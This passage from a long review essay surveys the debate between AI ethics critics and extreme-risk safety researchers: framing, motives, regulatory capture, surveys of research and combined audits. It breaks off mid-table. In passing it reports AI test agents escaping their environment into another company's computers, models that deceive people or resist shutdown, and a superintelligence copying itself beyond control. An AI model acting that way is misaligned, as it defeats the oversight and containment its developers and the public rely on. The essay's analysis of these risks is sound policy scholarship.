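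Talia Ringer, a computer scientist, thinks that people constantly attribute a company's actions to its tools, and that this benefits the company. If a tool is so clever that it might decide to destroy humanity, its actions look like its own choices, and its makers can "launder responsibility" through it. Ringer's example is the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was running routine tests in a closed environment, some of the tests were too hard, and the tools found a way out. That account leaves out the people who chose the tests, built the enclosure and decided how closely to watch it.

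Gebru had made a similar point to The Markup about the word "intelligent". She said people should describe what a model can do, because human-like language lets companies give up their duty to build safe systems. In *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, Barrett (2026) argues that company heads, too, talk about the danger as though they were passive witnesses to it.

The criticisms so far concern companies and their leaders, but Bareis and colleagues looked for the same habit among academics. They searched two databases of peer-reviewed work in September 2024, found 233 items, and kept 81 after removing duplicates and irrelevant papers. Most of these described AI as a standalone agent whose abilities simply grew. Almost none discussed the chips, money and institutions that this growth would need. Leggett, one exception, argued that the corporate market is already the uncontrolled machine that manipulates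 people.

The review is useful, but its search terms partly determined its results. Bareis and colleagues searched for phrases such as "rogue AI" and "human extinction", which select for papers on those subjects. They also left out work that had not been peer reviewed. Much safety research is published that way, and the three joint papers came out as preprints.

Those papers do describe models that deceive people or resist being shut down, but they assign the duties to developers. So a paper can call a model an agent and still hold its developer responsible. Similarly, a zoo is still responsible if its tiger mauls someone, and the law is often stricter with people who keep dangerous animals than with other people. Ringer's argument is much stronger against an interview or a company blog post, where the speaker can describe a model's behavior at length without mentioning the developer's responsibility.

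### What the word "frontier" leaves out

In the subtitle of *The harms of terminology*, Helfrich (2024) urges readers to reject "so-called 'frontier AI'". Anderljung and colleagues had used "frontier AI" in the title of their joint paper the year before, so Helfrich comes close to criticizing that paper by criticizing its vocabulary.

The blog Making Science Public (2023) engages more directly with the paper, quoting its account of why frontier models are hard to regulate. The blogger found no entry for "frontier AI" in the *Oxford English Dictionary*, only "frontier" as an adjective meaning pioneering or innovative, and was therefore surprised that the paper associated the word with danger rather than opportunity. *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024), published on Schneier on Security, argues that Americans have used the idea of a frontier as permission for land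 grabs and exploitation, and that AI companies could do the same.

The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the AI industry's power, has also criticized the term "foundation model", which came from Stanford. It says the name was meant to make the models, and the people promoting them, look like an unquestionable scientific advance.

None of this shows that a word ever changed a regulator's decision. The better argument is about what people take into account when they treat the model as the thing to regulate. A model is a file of numbers, and testing it can reveal an ability to design a virus, but not the worker who labelled the violent images, the police department that will trust its output, or the power station that supplied the electricity.

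Critics repeatedly point to harms that extreme-risk framing leaves out. In May 2026 Emily Bender told the BBC that AI companies direct attention elsewhere so that nobody minds "the environmental destruction and the labour exploitation" (quoted in Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026). Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, adds military AI and data centres, whose demand for power and water has set off local protests. Loi and colleagues noted that a prominent longtermist essay on the coming "intelligence explosion" never mentions ecological damage.

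The trouble may come partly from an inherited idea of safety. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns, Stoneham and seven co-authors, 2025) explains that safety engineers have for decades worked to limit physical harm to people, property and the environment. Governments and researchers now press them to add systemic harms, such as discrimination reproduced by an AI system. Anderljung and colleagues stayed close to the older idea when they wrote of "significant physical injury". But the older idea includes the environment, so it cannot explain why they left that out.

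Authors who leave these subjects out usually say that somebody else is dealing with them. A UK government research paper on frontier AI says that reducing today's risks is very important, but does not discuss them in detail because other good publications already do. The evaluation paper and the regulation paper gave similar justifications. This is reasonable for any single paper, since a paper on one kind of risk need not cover the others. But the critics worry that when one document after another refers the reader elsewhere, legislators will mistake the risks these documents cover for the full range of risks.

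### The people who name the danger choose the cure

Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, wrote that pretending AI threatens our existence raises the status of "the people closest to AI" and suggests the easier rules they would love to play by. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. Only a handful of companies can build, or closely study, the systems that might supposedly end civilization.
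2. A government that makes this its main worry needs those companies to explain the danger and help design the tests.
3. The companies would rather pass tests they helped to design than face lawsuits under laws they did not write.
4. They therefore have a motive to promote this danger above others, and the cure will tend to be one they can live with.

Gebru has made this argument most forcefully. In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), a podcast interview, she recalls asking Musk in 2015 why he feared AI more than climate change. He answered that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could. She interprets such talk as a coded message that AI will bring utopia if the speakers, who see themselves as the good guys, control it, and the apocalypse if anyone else does.

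Two days before Gebru appeared on Democracy Now!, President Trump signed voluntary safety standards at the White House alongside Musk, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and others (Goodman, 2026, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*). Gebru said the point of such self-policing is that nobody can hold company heads "liable through existing laws". Statutes against fraud and discrimination have no exception for software, and in her view a new regime for superintelligence mainly helps companies draw attention away from those laws.

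Loi and colleagues argue that existential risk in particular would appeal to a business because it doesn't threaten near-term profits. If AI stays under control, profits are safe, and if it escapes and kills everyone, profits no longer matter. A ruling on pollution or discrimination, by contrast, could cost the company money next year.

The dilemma is clever, but it ignores every outcome between those two. Amodei's hijacked internet would leave humanity alive and able to sue for hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and a company has good reason to fear such lawsuits. The argument therefore fails for most of what the joint papers call extreme risk, although it works for extinction.

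The pause letter is also a poor target for this criticism. Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter promoted priorities that benefit supporters of the Future of Life Institute, and Reuters noted that the Musk Foundation is a major donor to the institute. Yet the letter also stated that decisions about AI development "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", a point on which Gebru could agree.

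Claims about motive are unreliable evidence. Gebru told Duran that OpenAI and Anthropic had been talking more about doom ahead of selling shares to the public, and that they were now using it as an excuse not to sell them. Both may be true, but if such talk counts as proof of motive whether or not the companies sell shares, it is little help in explaining why they talk this way.

The joint papers provide some better evidence for this argument. The evaluation paper's advice to developers matches the argument's second step almost word for word, though the fines and licences in the regulation paper count against the fourth step. Establishing whether company staff shaped the remedies requires evidence of who wrote, funded and lobbied for what.

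### Whose danger counts

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, says the way companies and governments use AI already endangers low-wage workers, Black people, women, disabled people and people in countries close to climate catastrophe. For some of them, she says in an interview quoted in Doug Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, the threat is existential. She argues that if society acts only when the danger reaches the most privileged person in the world, it has decided that the earlier victims did not matter until then. Mitchell told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

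That argument is about justice, and it holds even if the victims know nothing special about AI. Critics argue separately that they do, because people who live with a system see it fail in ways its makers never thought to check. Buolamwini and Gebru found that commercial face analysis that looked fine on average performed poorly on dark-skinned women. More recently, AlgorithmWatch researchers studied chatbots during regional elections in Germany and national elections in Switzerland. They found that the safeguards against election misinformation did not reliably recognize and protect regional candidates, a failure that a tester in California would be unlikely to test for.

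Together, these critiques support giving affected communities a say before companies and ministers settle the priorities. Whittaker was criticizing doom narratives in general, and Mitchell was criticizing the pause letter. Civil society groups made the same complaint about the Bletchley summit in an open letter about who was missing. The complaint also applies to the joint papers, since Brundage and colleagues admitted who was missing from their own workshop.

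In a 2024 paper, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres addressed who was there if affected communities were not. The paper examines the ideologies behind artificial general intelligence (AGI), the hypothetical AI that would match people at nearly everything. Gebru and Torres group seven of these ideologies under the acronym TESCREAL, which Bareis and colleagues spell out as Transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, Cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and Longtermism. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explains that the same few names kept appearing in several of these movements, and that linking each person to each ideology throughout the paper had become unmanageable. Gebru was mainly interested in eugenics, the old project of breeding better humans, and how it influenced both the wish to build AGI and people's hopes for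 it.

The critics target a movement rather than the joint papers, though the two overlap. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Torres often names, founded the Oxford institute that Leung and Dafoe left for their labs. Whether a model can help an amateur make a virus still depends on the model, not on these intellectual ties or its testers' beliefs about the far future. The ties do matter in deciding which dangers deserve funding, because ranking dangers requires values, and these values come from a small circle.

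The critics rarely discuss the limits of what experiencing harm can teach. A woman who spent six months in jail over a false match is an authority on false matches, but she knows no more than anyone else about engineered pandemics, and nobody has lived through a loss of control over AI. She is still owed a say, though her experience is no guide to how much others should worry about things that have never happened.

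### False, or only badly ranked?

These critics differ on whether AI could kill everyone. Gebru thinks the idea is nonsense. She complained to Duran that journalists make her prove "magical machine gods" do not exist, when the burden of proof should be on the people who believe in them. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay against the extinction statement, calls the scenario extremely unlikely because a rogue superintelligence would face many physical limits and researchers would have many chances to intervene.

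*No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) makes a narrower objection. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, wrote it two days before Amodei's essay appeared. He accepts that AI carries many real risks and defends Jacob Coxon against personal attacks, but he rejects the prospect that humanity might be gone by 2030. AlgorithmWatch is closer to the safety camp and says that it takes long-term risks seriously. So does the bioethicist Jecker (2024), who, together with her co-authors, argues that existential risk diverts attention but wants a wider view that includes it.

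A critic who thinks extreme risk is a fantasy will consider all spending on it wasted, and probably nothing short of disaster will change their mind. A critic who thinks the risk is real but overfunded is arguing about its share of the money, and an event like the Hugging Face break-in ought to change the share they consider right. That break-in, and the mathematics that alarmed the Fields medallists, have also made it harder to dismiss the systems as weak. They can be faulty and unreliable, as Gebru still says, but a tool that gets out of its test environment and into another company's computers is not weak. Ringer's essay also makes sense only if the tools are powerful.

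Barrett and Gebru also disagree about self-regulation, though both think the company heads are misdirecting the public. Gebru thinks self-regulation is what the companies want. Barrett thinks their leaders call for national and global rules because these will take so long, and meanwhile avoid doing what they could do tomorrow. In his view, Amodei should slow down his own company if he believes that AI companies must slow down. Barrett wants "truly vigorous self-regulation" at once, with Congress turning the parts that work into law.

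Even so, several critics share a practical claim that safety researchers could accept. Barrett wrote in 2023 that anyone who fears the most extreme harms should begin with guardrails against fraud, disinformation and cyberattacks, because those dangers already exist. Noema starts from present harms and argues that work on mass surveillance or military misuse also makes distant disasters less likely. This seems right for hacking, but it is harder to see how a ban on biased hiring software would help with a model that resists being shut down.

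### What they would do instead

Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Mitchell, who wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, asked regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. Much of the critics' later programme develops these three priorities.

For Gebru, accountability begins with liability under existing laws. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) would add rules for particular uses. It argues that AI is not a single thing, so a chatbot that talks to children needs different treatment from an algorithm that sets prices, and that legislators should start from an accurate description of each harm. AlgorithmWatch is developing fundamental rights impact assessments, in which an organization works out whose rights a system could damage. The method is a systematic way to compare risks, but it also has to include a statement of its limits and participation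 by a range of people.

Some of the critics' transparency demands concern basic scientific practice. In *Timnit Gebru* (Satyanarayana, 2026), an interview for *Scientific American*, Gebru calls her field "corporate-driven and sloppy". She says researchers fail to document their work properly and test models on data used to train them, which makes the results unreliable. Gebru blames the way research is funded, and her first reform would be to fund science from sources other than corporations and the military. She finds hope in tiny organizations such as Te Hiku Media in New Zealand, which builds language-revival tools on a small budget.

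Labour is the least developed part of the critics' programme. AlgorithmWatch investigates the conditions of people who train AI systems, and the 2023 statement condemns their exploitation, but condemning exploitation is less concrete than proposing a wage floor or a right to organize. The joint papers list many duties and enforcement powers and are far more specific about what a law would contain.

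Existing law is also less reliable than it sounds. It was in force during all fourteen wrongful arrests, and the people arrested still went to jail before they went to court. To sue, a victim must show what went wrong and who caused it, which is difficult for someone who never learns that an algorithm turned her down. Transparency would give her evidence to take to a judge.

The weakness is worse for extreme risks, because liability depends on the defendant being able to pay. A company that caused hundreds of billions of dollars in damage might go bankrupt, so the threat of a lawsuit can deter it only up to the value of what it owns. Anderljung and colleagues wanted inspections before release to guard against harms of roughly this size. The critics can answer that AI has not yet caused harm on this scale.

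## Replies from defenders of the papers, and the case for combining the two agendas

Defenders of the joint papers think it would be reckless to wait for damage on that scale before inspecting anything. But most of their public replies defend something else, such as the open letters or the sincerity of company heads. A few coauthors have replied in blog posts and articles, speaking only for themselves.

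### A paper about one danger

Defenders think the joint papers can focus on extreme risks without denying that AI causes other harms. Anderljung and colleagues open *Frontier AI Regulation* by granting that the risks of present-day models have "rightfully" led to calls for oversight, before narrowing their subject. In *Paper launch*, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that took part in the work, put bias, discrimination and misinformation ahead of novel weapons.

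Two of the paper's six main authors, Markus Anderljung and the economist Anton Korinek, went further in *Lawfare* in January 2024. They noted that building an apartment block gets more public oversight than building a frontier model, and thought the recent turmoil on OpenAI's board had exposed the limits of self-regulation. They also listed reducing discrimination and protecting workers among the remaining tasks, and wanted "the affected parties" to help decide which risks are acceptable. This was a larger commitment than the 2023 paper's offer to give consumer representatives a part in setting standards, but they did not explain how affected parties would take part in these decisions.

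The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote both the 2020 paper and the evaluation paper, has replied at greater length. His *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, posted in June 2023, asks whether we should ignore future sea-level rise because climate change is already causing droughts. A year later, people were asking him to stop talking about catastrophe because it would "suck all the air out of the room". His *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* answers that nobody tells climate campaigners to keep quiet for the sake of child labourers.

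It is hard to accuse Bengio of indifference to the critics' concerns, because he worked on the Montreal Declaration, an early statement on the responsible use of AI, and agrees with them that a small and unrepresentative group holds most of the expertise and power in AI.

However, the climate comparison is weaker than it looks. Droughts and rising seas have the same cause, so cutting emissions helps with both. Bengio thinks AI harms also have a common cause, because biased and runaway systems both result from building machines and companies whose goals do not match society's. That may be true, but no single policy reduces this mismatch the way a carbon tax reduces emissions. The two AI camps also often compete for the same parliamentary hearing, whereas campaigners against child labour rarely compete with climate campaigners for one.

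These replies address the charge that the authors do not care about present harms, but not the complaint that the papers repeatedly leave those harms to others.

### Taking the distraction argument apart

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, give the distraction argument its most careful treatment. The seven authors, who include Chomanski and Prunkl, reconstruct it from a *Nature* editorial, a blog post by the philosopher David Thorstad, and reporting on critics such as Gebru. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

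1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. Technology executives dominate debates about policy while arguing for self-regulation.
3. AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
4. Political leaders aim their bills at future AI.

Another premise is that anything with these effects distracts from the harm AI does today. It follows that talk of existential risk is a distraction.

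Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect is real, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI did grow almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the concern about existential risk. Executives are prominent, but they were already powerful, and executives in the tobacco and energy industries usually played dangers down. (Kayser-Bril used tobacco to argue the reverse.) As for companies' framing, Google's chief executive called his own product's biased and historically inaccurate images "unacceptable" in 2024 and took the feature offline. That same year, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that the company's contracts stopped staff from reporting safety risks, which a company would be unlikely to do if it wanted everyone to talk about existential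 risk. Politicians had also continued to make rules about deepfakes, fraud and bias.

Swoboda and colleagues concede that some distraction is possible. For example, someone worried about present harms might pay to remove bias from training data, while someone worried about losing control of AI might consider that a waste of money. But they find the claim as a whole "largely unsupported".

That verdict is fair to the argument Swoboda and colleagues built, but a critic could build a better one. Their version requires talk of extinction to have *caused* the executives' prominence. Kayser-Bril needs only the weaker claim that powerful people found the subject useful, and ChatGPT's popularity doesn't refute that. Swoboda and colleagues say they care more about the logic than about what any particular critic meant, and they drew on the media rather than on critiques of governance papers. One of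 them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Evidence that attention to one risk reduces attention to another would have to come from measurements such as Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

They also examine the idea that human failings lie behind every AI danger, so that fixing the failings would make research on rogue machines unnecessary. Barrett's advice to begin with fraud and cyberattacks is a weaker version of this idea. They reply that people have to study a disaster to learn which failings would lead to it, and that if every possible mistake counts as a human failing, the claim is true of all technology and therefore uninformative. These replies work against anyone who thinks present-day safeguards are enough. They don't affect Ringer's argument, because she was asking who is accountable for the damage.

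The Noema essay claimed that people would get many chances to stop a dangerous machine. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that any of these chances would be much use once a superintelligence existed, since it could earn money, persuade people and copy itself to other computers. This will not persuade readers who doubt that such a machine is possible, because they dispute the very abilities that Swoboda and colleagues assume it would have. The reply is more convincing about the earlier chances. People would have to recognize a dangerous system in time and then agree with their competitors not to build it. No lab joined the pause in 2023. That supports worrying about AI, but it also supports critics who say that company heads who warn of extinction do not act on their warnings.

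### Who knows enough to write the rules

Calo suspected that fear of catastrophe makes governments dependent on the companies that understand the technology. Anderljung and Korinek accept this dependence, but argue that because industry has far more technical expertise than any regulator, the company should have to prove that its model is safe for the riskiest systems. If the regulator had to prove the model dangerous, any gap in the regulator's knowledge would favour the company.

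Writing detailed rules also requires people who know how companies build models. Anderljung and Korinek point out that computing power, the usual basis for a threshold, is only a rough guide to a model's capabilities, and that those capabilities are only a rough guide to its danger. Someone has to keep adjusting the threshold, and in 2023 many of the people best able to do so worked at the labs.

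Helen Toner, another coauthor of the 2020 paper, sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023. In *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, Arnold and Toner (2024) want governments to end the dependence by paying public servants better and hiring them faster, so that industry cannot outpace or manipulate its regulators. They add that even the companies know too little. Testers prod a model until it produces bad output, which yields anecdotes instead of repeatable measurements, and a marketing team can choose the anecdotes that flatter the company.

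All this makes a good case for consulting lab staff, but not for letting them choose the subject. It also doesn't address the critics' point that other kinds of knowledge matter. After the British government set up its Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023, a writer at the Edinburgh Futures Institute observed that the taskforce planned to recruit technical experts "at start-up speed" and take advice from AI researchers and national security specialists. These experts can test whether a model writes malicious code, but they have no particular insight into what happens to a benefits claimant when an office trusts the model's answer.

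### Warnings from people with no AI company

In October 2026, a month after Amodei's essay, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026) published *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. It disputes the claim that AI companies talk about doom to sell products, hide present harms or get their competitors banned. Alexander thinks all three explanations are "clearly false".

His first piece of evidence is that people outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey in which over half of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or a comparably bad outcome. He also points to the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton now campaign about the danger, while Yann LeCun, who is not worried, runs a $3 billion AI company. Hinton is a slightly awkward example of an independent expert,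 since he worked at Google until 2023, when he resigned to speak freely.

Others gave up money to issue their warnings. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, which could have cost him $2 million in shares. Paul Christiano had left in 2021 to found a non-profit. Alexander does not discuss the joint papers, but both men co-wrote the evaluation paper, Kokotajlo while he was still at OpenAI. Their involvement makes it harder to read the paper as company publicity.

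Alexander then turns to the company heads. A transcript from October 2013 shows Amodei debating how to reduce the risk from superintelligence, when he had no job in the technology industry and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he told a podcast that he feared an arms race between developers and hoped they could learn to cooperate. The ideas behind his 2026 proposal for pacing the frontier therefore predate Anthropic's need for investors.

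This refutes the claim that companies invented the danger. It does much less to weaken the argument about who chooses the remedy, because people can sincerely fear something and still prefer the remedy that suits them. Gebru's description of executives who see themselves as the good guys fits Amodei at least as well if he is sincere as if he is cynical.

One of Alexander's own stories supports the critics. In 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley proposed a coalition of labs that would eventually work with an international body like NATO. As Hedley remembers it, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. In Alexander's telling, Brockman's side usually got its way. If a lab whose staff believed in the danger could still let commercial pressure override a safety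 plan, the staff's sincerity does little to protect the public.

### People who reject the division

Some researchers think both sides are wrong to keep the two agendas separate. In July 2023 *Science* published "AI safety on whose terms?" by the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. They objected to the narrow technical agenda that companies and governments were pursuing in the name of safety. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar describes their alternative as "sociotechnical" safety, which treats an AI system as part of a system that includes the people and institutions around it. According to Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach*, they thought the technical agenda could not settle how companies should be accountable to the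 public, and wanted it to include the values of many more groups.

In Kimberlee Williams's case, a sociotechnical investigator would ask about the email list and the detectives as well as the program's error rate. The approach works for extreme risks too. An investigation of the Hugging Face break-in would cover the staff decisions that Ringer pointed to as well as the agents that got out. Lazar and Nelson's criticism fits the evaluation paper, which sets structural risks aside, although they were not reviewing a joint paper.

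In November 2023, Lazar helped bring the two communities together for a two-day workshop at Stanford, described in Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024). An account from the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, one of the hosts, calls community advocacy groups a notable omission from much safety work. Participants did not settle what role these groups should have. They also asked how ordinary people could keep some influence over the rules that companies train into their models, as citizens do over a constitution through lawsuits and civil disobedience.

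Another way to remove the division between the two agendas is to define safety broadly enough to include both. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defines it as preventing or reducing harm from AI systems, so work on bias and privacy counts as much as work on rogue machines, and each project has to be judged on its merits. The definition is tidy, but people who accept it can still disagree about how to divide funding.

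In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) looked at what safety researchers do. They argue that equating safety with existential risk can exclude people who work on safety for other reasons, mislead the public about the field, and turn people who doubt the extinction forecasts against safety measures in general.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work in November 2023 and added papers that cite, or are cited by, influential studies. They kept 383 of the 2,783 candidates. The most common subject was noise and outliers, meaning bad data that makes a system fail. Other papers dealt with poor monitoring, deliberate attacks, or badly specified goals. The smallest of the eight categories was undesirable behaviour, which includes resistance to correction, and only some of its papers discussed existential risk directly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude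 that AI safety is a branch of ordinary safety engineering, like aviation safety, and should welcome people with many different motives.

The review found such breadth partly because it searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". Engineers call any program that copes with messy data "robust", which few people in this dispute mean by AI safety. The review also left out the online forums where much of the existential-risk work appears, as its authors admit. It does show that ministers who want safety advice have a wide choice of experts, but it cannot show which experts they listen to, which was the critics' complaint.

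### What 3,555 papers show

A year later, in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) measured how often researchers in the two fields engage with each other's ideas. Their ethics sample consisted of all 1,775 papers from the field's two main conferences since 2018. Safety has no such conference, so they added work from 35 labs and individual researchers, including preprints, to their earlier collection, for a total of 1,780 safety papers.

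They had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, give each paper two scores from 1 to 4 based on its full text. *Engagement* is how directly the paper deals with the other field's positions or with the tension between the fields. *Integration* is how far it joins the two fields' concerns in one framework. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high, and the papers fall into four groups according to whether they score high or low on each scale. The count excludes 19 papers that had no full text online.

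| Group | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a refusal to deal with the dispute, but the scores cannot show whether anyone refused. A paper about image classifiers and blurry photographs counts as disengaged even though its author had no reason to mention the other field. The 95.4% figure therefore shows that the two literatures mostly don't mention each other. Only 32 papers are openly hostile, although ethics papers are over four times as likely to be hostile as safety papers.

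The small counts are less certain than they look. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers by hand to check the model. Agreement was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Where scores differed, they read the model's reasons and sometimes changed their own scores, after which agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62. Some of that improvement came from people changing their scores to match the model's. They also checked only 100 papers from the disengaged group. If just 2% of that group were misclassified, the model would have missed about 67 papers, more than the bridging group contains.

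The papers' subjects are better evidence of whether the agendas can combine. AI ethics and AI safety researchers both study how to explain a model's decisions, test models properly and teach them human values. Ethics researchers have complained that many benchmarks never define what they measure, and safety researchers have found that a probe meant to detect truthfulness may be detecting the word "not". Both groups have the same concern about validity. But the safety papers include almost no methods for letting the people affected take part in design.

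Papers in the three smaller groups name discrimination and related harms as a risk more often than disengaged papers do (42–50% against 35%), but they less often offer methods for making systems fairer (18–25% against 30%). The individual differences are not statistically significant after correction, so this is only a hint that combining the two agendas may not be easy. The pattern fits a danger that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh themselves describe, that researchers will cite the other side's concerns as cover without changing their own work.

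They prefer "critical bridging", working on shared problems while openly acknowledging real disagreements. Their five suggestions for joint work include public oversight. Of the 38 safety papers in the bridging group, 13 covered subjects such as audits and incident reports, but only one of the 21 ethics papers did.

### One audit, two sets of measurements

Audits are also on Arnold and Toner's list of policies that both camps could support for their own reasons, along with public expertise, better measurement, incident tracking, compulsory disclosure and clear liability. Bengio similarly argues that much of the machinery for catching unfair systems would also catch catastrophic ones. The list is more than the labs' agenda with a few concessions, since liability is what Gebru asks for first. However, she wants courts to use existing laws, while Anderljung and Korinek think that holding companies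 liable for reckless releases would probably need new ones.

Suppose a government agency uses a chatbot, built on a frontier model, to decide who gets unemployment benefit, and two auditors arrive to inspect it. One follows Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, who want outsiders to verify developers' claims about safety and security. The other follows the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. In that document, as Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, explains, independent audits belong to an idea of safety that includes discrimination and bias. Their plans might look like this:

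| | Safety auditor | Ethics auditor |
|---|---|---|
| What they examine | The developer: its models (including those it uses only internally), its security and how it makes decisions | The agency's whole process, from training data to appeals |
| What they measure | Whether the model can help with weapons or cyberattacks, and how easily someone could steal it | Wrongful refusals by race, sex and disability; pay of data workers; time to win an appeal |
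| Whom they ask | Biologists, security specialists, the developer's staff | Claimants, caseworkers, data workers |
| What they do about a failure | Have the developer withhold or guard the model | Have the agency stop using it for this purpose and compensate people |

The two auditors would also count errors differently. Suppose 10,000 people are entitled to the benefit, and 1,000 of them belong to a minority. The chatbot wrongly refuses 1% of the majority, which is 90 people, and 11% of the minority, which is 110. The overall error rate is only 2%, so the ethics auditor has to split it by group to see the disparity. The safety auditor, meanwhile, asks the model in 10,000 different ways for help with a dangerous virus and gets usable help once. Even that 0.01% rate is a safety failure, because an attacker needs only one success and can keep trying.

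Ethics and safety auditors both need a company's unpublished records, independence from the company, and a log of past incidents, which is a good reason to create one right of access instead of fighting for two. A combined audit could also catch fixes that cause new harm. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote a finding that methods for reducing toxic language have made models biased against marginalized groups, which a safety auditor who measured only toxic language would miss.

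### On whose terms

Critics answer that the ethics half of such an audit would be dropped first. In November 2023, on the day the Bletchley summit opened, US Vice President Kamala Harris defined AI safety to include threats to individuals and vulnerable communities as well as to humanity. Many listeners applauded. Although the speech broadened the list of harms, Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, objected that it still anchored policy to "safe AI", the extreme-risk side's term.

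The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the leading labs' industry body, has since published a report on its members' approach to third-party assessment. The labs would use outside assessors "where appropriate" to check their own extreme-risk frameworks and to complement internal processes. Each company would decide when an assessment was appropriate. The report leaves out broader AI auditing and compliance with regulations.

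Independence from a lab does not guarantee that audits will cover bias and labour. Miles Brundage, who envisaged such audits in a 2020 paper, has since left OpenAI. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he introduces a non-profit that hopes to make audits of frontier AI universal. Its founding paper, *Frontier AI Auditing*, is tougher than the 2020 paper in several ways. It calls for access to non-public information and sets out four levels of assurance, the lowest of which, Fortune (2026) reports, resembles the limited outside testing that labs already allow. But it defines the audit as a check on safety and security, and the definition omits bias and labour.

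This may have a more ordinary explanation than anyone's influence. John P. Nelson (2026), in *What Do We Want From AI?*, points out that what benefits one group often harms another, as with managers and workers, so people can agree about AI ethics only "on the tamest of terms". His example is the one-sentence statement on extinction. Everyone wants to avoid dying, but someone will always oppose publishing what data workers earn, usually the company that pays them. A coalition that needs the company's cooperation will be tempted to drop the issue.

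Arnold and Toner would reply that the alternative is worse. They write that technology lobbyists are winning while the two camps attack each other, and one well-known investor's manifesto lists both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" as enemies. They also propose ways to keep the labs from setting the terms. The US government could buy only AI that an independent auditor had certified, and a public board could supervise the auditors, as one already does for accountants. Critics could accept that bargain if the same law specified what the ethics auditor measures and gave claimants the results, but a promise to add these provisions later would leave critics no better off than the joint papers did.

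## Does attention to catastrophe reduce attention to present harms?

Some critics predict that attention to extreme risk will crowd out present harms, and expect an audit covering both to drop bias and labour first. They have mostly made this charge against open letters, summits and company heads. Nobody seems to have measured how joint lab–academic papers affect attention, so the evidence concerns headlines, research output and hearings.

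Attention to catastrophe could crowd out attention to present harms in at least three groups. Members of the public might worry less about biased software after reading about extinction. Researchers might stop working on bias to study how AI could escape human control. Lawmakers might devote their hearings and bills to catastrophic risks. Any one of these could happen without the others, since a senator can ignore wrongful arrests even while voters care about them as much as before. Both sides tend to treat evidence about one group as settling the question for all three.

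### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 different people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered 69 hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards.

Hoes and Gilardi had one group of participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, a third about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers started from real headlines but had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not distort the results.

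Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In February they rated how capable AI was of causing each one. Hoes and Gilardi later realised that this question probably mixed up an outcome's likelihood with its impact, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In June they asked all three questions. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average answer. The figures in brackets are p-values adjusted for the number of hypotheses, and those below 0.05 conventionally count as significant.

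| What participants rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
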